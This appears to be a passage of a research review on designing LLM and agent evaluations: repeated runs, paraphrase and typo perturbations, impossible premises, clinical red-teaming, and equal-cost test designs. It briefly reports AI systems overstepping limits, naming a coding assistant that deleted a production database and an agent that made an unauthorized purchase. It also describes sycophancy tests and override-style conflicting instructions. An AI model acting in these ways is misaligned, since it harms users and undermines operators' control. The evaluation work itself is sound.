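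The size of the new test depends on how rare the failure is. A hundred runs of each version would detect a change as large as the one the scope statement made, from 12% to 0.4%, about 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference between Sol's 0.135% and Astra's 0.063%, an evaluator would need roughly 40,000 tasks with each model. Few operators can run that many for every new prompt or tool. If the possible harm is reversible, they can release the change to a small share of users first and watch the failure rate there. If it isn't, they should not give the agent the new tool or permission until they have tested it.

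## What average scores missed in published studies

Testing variants and repeats requires extra model calls. These are easiest to justify if they reveal a failure that the average hid, that recurs when the same input is run again, and that a table of scores by category would not have shown. Few published studies report enough to check all three conditions, but many report enough to check at least one.

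### Agents that became more accurate

Rabanser and colleagues measured twelve aspects of agents' reliability on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that need web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had no known errors. They ran every task five times. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as field names and date formats.

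Accuracy rose steadily across models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its results, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In March 2026, the researchers had told NIST of a similar pattern across 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to require repeated runs in agent tests instead of treating them as optional.

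Repeated runs added information here that a breakdown by difficulty would not have provided, because consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others.

The consistency score is as high for reliable failure as for reliable success. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on every task scores 0.36, and so does one that succeeds 80% of the time, even though the chance of five successes in a row is 0.03% for the first and 33% for the second. Newer agents may therefore be more dependable even if their consistency score hasn't risen. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task, but it may also be because a weak model that fails most tasks every time scores well.

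The robustness score was an agent's accuracy under each change divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Most agents scored near 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Paraphrased instructions had a larger effect, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a lot of accuracy. The researchers suggest that an agent on an open-ended task may read a reworded question slightly differently and then follow a different line of search, while on τ-bench it has few valid actions to choose from.

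If a rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. The cap also makes noise look like a loss, because good luck can't raise the score above 1. For example, an agent that is 60% accurate, has a within-context variance of 0.1 and doesn't react to wording would score about 0.97 on average, given five runs of 26 tasks in each condition.

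A judge model also checked the τ-bench transcripts for broken rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. An accuracy score would not have shown this, but sorting the failures by type did, without repeats or paraphrases.

### Impossible questions and conflicting instructions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests. Six kinds of change did not alter the correct answer: paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. Each had five levels of severity. The mildest conflicting instruction was a suggestion with a word like "perhaps", and the strongest was presented as an administrator's override. A seventh kind made the problem unanswerable, so the model should have refused or pointed out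 the fault.

The middle columns of the table give the share of correct answers, weighted towards tests whose text changed most.

| | Original problems | Paraphrase | Conflicting instructions | Impossible premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.871 | 0.07–0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 | 0.917 | 0.740 | 0.07–0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.893 | 0.867 | 0.692 | 0.07–0.08 |
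| Phi4-mini | 0.723 | 0.685 | 0.561 | 0.47 |

The two strongest models kept at least 80% of their original accuracy under every change that preserved the answer, except at the highest level of conflicting instructions. GPT-4o-mini also fell below that threshold when the problem contained irrelevant sentences or extra background.

The clearest failure is on problems with impossible premises, where three of the four models nearly always did the arithmetic and returned a number. Each model answered each changed problem only once, but chance can't explain a failure rate above 90% over dozens of problems. The instruction to return a final number in a fixed format may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models identified missing information in 92% to 95% of cases under the same instruction. GPT-4o-mini, one of the tested models, judged these answers, and Golsefid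 did not compare its judgments with people's.

An ordinary score on the 100 problems could not have revealed this failure, since all of them have answers. If the five types of unanswerable problem were equally common, about 78 tests had an impossible premise, under 2% of the suite, so failing all of them would hardly move the overall average. A plain table of scores by type is enough to show the problem, without the ladder of severity.

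The ladder also made the result harder to interpret. Average accuracy fell sharply at level 5, and Golsefid attributes this to the impossible premises, which were all at that level. That can't be right for Phi4-mini, which scored 0.47 on impossible premises but averaged 0.41 across level 5, so other tests at that level must have pulled its average down.

Counting failures under conflicting instructions requires a judgement about what the model should do. Golsefid counted any change of answer as wrong. That is reasonable if the added text represents an attack, but less so if it comes from a user entitled to change the task.

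### Complete failures in a clinical test

In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 690 medical scenarios written by clinicians. Many scenarios included a deliberate difficulty, such as missing or conflicting details. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1, and clinicians checked about a tenth of them. The researchers all work at John Snow Labs, which sells AI for healthcare.

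| | Mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| CALM v3 | 0.926 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest mean but scored zero at least once. The standard deviation of its scores was 0.070, so at most three of the 690 could have been zeros. Each zero lowered the mean by only 0.0014, too little for the failure to show.

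Nobody knows whether these failures would recur, because clinicians reviewed only one answer per model and scenario, or 760 answers in all (10% of the total). Opus may resemble model A from the opening example. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing completely on any scenario, 690 answers would include at least one zero about half the time. Or it may resemble model B and fail every time in one scenario. Running that scenario 20 more times would show which model it resembles.

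Feier and colleagues conclude that the variance and the lowest score are better indicators of clinical reliability than the mean. But their table also gives a reason not to rely on the lowest score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model with the second-lowest mean, has a lowest score level with GPT-5's and well above Opus's. Each model's lowest score comes from a single answer, so another run could easily change the order.

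Breaking the scores down by the study's nine categories revealed a broader weakness in areas such as medical coding, billing and liability, where mean scores were 0.79 to 0.83. It would not have exposed the answers that scored zero, because one zero in a category of about 77 scenarios lowers the mean by little more than 0.01. An evaluator can find the zeros just by sorting the answers by score and reading the worst ones, which requires no further model calls.

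The clinicians also caught failures that the automatic scoring had missed. GPT-5, the judge, tended to give too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step, for example in cases involving suicidal thoughts or chest pain. Scoring more variants with the same judge would have repeated that error.

### Tests that found little or nothing

In mid-2026, participants in a training programme spent five days rewording alignment evaluations. They tested 14 models for honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using 26 variations of the prompts, from typing errors to changes of tone. The effects were noisy and mostly inconsistent. Results were no steadier for more capable models or milder changes.

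The experiment could have detected only very large effects. It had two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy. The participants ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times. For honesty, each variation therefore gave eight answers per model to compare with 40 from the original prompts. If a model was dishonest half the time, a variation would have had to change that rate by about 54 percentage points to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. An effect shared by all 14 models could have been detected at about 15 points, but the evidence would still have come from only two prompts.

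Making many comparisons creates the opposite problem, because some effects will appear by chance. Twenty-six variations, 14 models and three evaluations give 1,092 comparisons, and chance alone would make about 55 significant at the 5% level. The one consistent finding was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, mostly in the less capable models, but the researchers worried about picking out one result from so many. They also found that, for sycophancy, nearly all models changed more between wordings than between repeats of the original prompt. This suggests that wording had some effect, but that its direction varied by model and prompt.

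*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) was better able to detect a shift. It describes situations in which a model must choose whether to deal first with a living subject or an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning, which left 262 pairs. In four models, the study found no statistically reliable change in how often the living subject came first.

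If answers differed in a fifth of the pairs, a test of that size would detect a net shift of about eight percentage points 80% of the time. The null result therefore makes a large change in the average unlikely. Individual answers could still have changed without affecting the average, for example if 26 prompts moved in each direction.

Rewording can also remove a finding. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares simple and emotional user objections to a model's answer. In earlier work, the researchers had found the largest difference in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, where emotional objections multiplied the odds of unsettling the answer by four. That difference disappeared when they averaged over five wordings of each kind of objection, but the differences in three other models remained. An evaluator who tested only one wording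 would have reported all four differences with equal confidence.

### Typing errors, paraphrases and newer models

*Brittlebench* applies different kinds of change to the same six multiple-choice benchmarks, so the effects of those changes are directly comparable. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind.

| | Typing errors and other word-level damage | Added characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
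|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

All eight models scored between 6.5 and 9.4 points lower on questions with word-level damage, a loss that scores on the benchmark's clean questions did not show. Each condition was run only once, but a loss this consistent is unlikely to be luck. Three people and a judge model checked samples of the altered questions and found that almost all kept the information needed for the answer. Letting Opus reason before answering only slightly reduced its average loss on the three most damaging changes of this kind, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

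Paraphrasing the questions lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by less than 1.2 points. The exception was GPT-5 run with minimal reasoning, so its result may not apply to GPT-5 with more reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers say it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

The study also attributes over a quarter of the commercial models' variance, and about half of most open models', to changes in the prompt. These figures are upper limits because they include variation between repeats. The share was especially high on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The researchers take this as a sign that models have nearly mastered the test, but guessing would also produce a high share.

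Newer or larger models aren't always more consistent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. In two model families, sensitivity to paraphrase tended to rise with size, and turning on reasoning increased it in both models tested. Less sensitive models also tended to choose better robot trajectories.

New failures appeared in these studies mainly when the change introduced a kind of input that the ordinary benchmark lacked, such as typing errors, impossible premises or forceful conflicting instructions. Paraphrases of clean questions mostly moved averages by a point or so, which fits the small share of variance due to wording in the earlier decompositions. Some of the larger effects in older work came from the scoring. Agents on open-ended tasks and the robot-scoring models are exceptions. Repeated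 runs seldom revealed a new kind of failure, but they showed how often a known one recurred, which matters when every attempt has to succeed.

### A fair comparison at equal cost

Some of what a study of variants finds may be due to its extra model calls, so a fair comparison with an ordinary test would use the same number of calls for both.

Suppose an evaluator can collect 3,000 answers. They could use 3,000 different items in their original wording, 300 items in ten variants each, or 3,000 items with the ten variants rotated across them. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one failure for each of three imaginary faults.

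| The model fails on | 3,000 original items | 300 items, ten variants each | 3,000 items, variants in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item in 1,000, however worded | 95% | 26% | 95% |
| 5% of items, but only in one new variant | 0% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| One random combination of item and wording in 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In this example, testing the same item in ten variants is never better than rotation, and is much worse for a fault that depends on the item. Its advantage is in diagnosis, because it shows directly whether the wording caused the failure. After a rotated test, the evaluator can get the same information by rerunning only the failed items in their original wording, several times each.

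The calculation counts model calls but not the work of writing questions. In Messing's test on MMLU, differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance, so the recommended design used all 170 questions left after the pilot before using calls on more wordings.

Repeated runs can also help when a model is consistent. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses agreement between runs of the same task to justify a narrower confidence interval. With 1,100 answers per model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its intervals were narrower on average than those from random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 31%. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) works out the trade-off between items and repeats when measuring how judges respond to prompt changes. More items reduce the error from differences between items. More repeats reduce one part of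 the noise between calls, while the other part depends only on the total number of calls.

All three studies compare designs by how precisely they estimate a number. None counts the failures each design finds, or checks whether users later encounter those failures.

Rabanser and colleagues come closest to such a check. They list three real incidents: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without permission, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. For each incident, they name measures from their set of twelve that could have given early warning. But they didn't run those measures on the three systems, and with twelve to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits an incident afterwards. An ordinary set of legal questions with an answer key might also have caught the chatbot's errors.

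A proper test would start before a model's release. Three teams would each get the same number of model calls and the same amount of staff time. One would run a large ordinary benchmark and break down the results by category, one would test fewer items with many variants of each, and one would use rotation. Each team would then submit a ranked list of the failures it expects once the model is in use, described precisely enough for someone else to recognise. The lists should be the same length, because otherwise a team could get more predictions right just by listing more failures.

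After release, other people would look for failures in a random sample of real requests, in monitoring records and in incident reports. Without knowing which team wrote each list, they would decide which failures it had predicted and weight them by severity. Developers will fix some of the predicted failures before anyone encounters them, which would make those predictions look like false alarms. To avoid this, the researchers would keep the original version and run it on the sampled requests with simulated tools.

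If one design predicts 60% of failures and another 40%, and their successes are independent, the test would need about 100 distinct failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Any one model has fewer severe failures than that, so several developers would have to pool their results.
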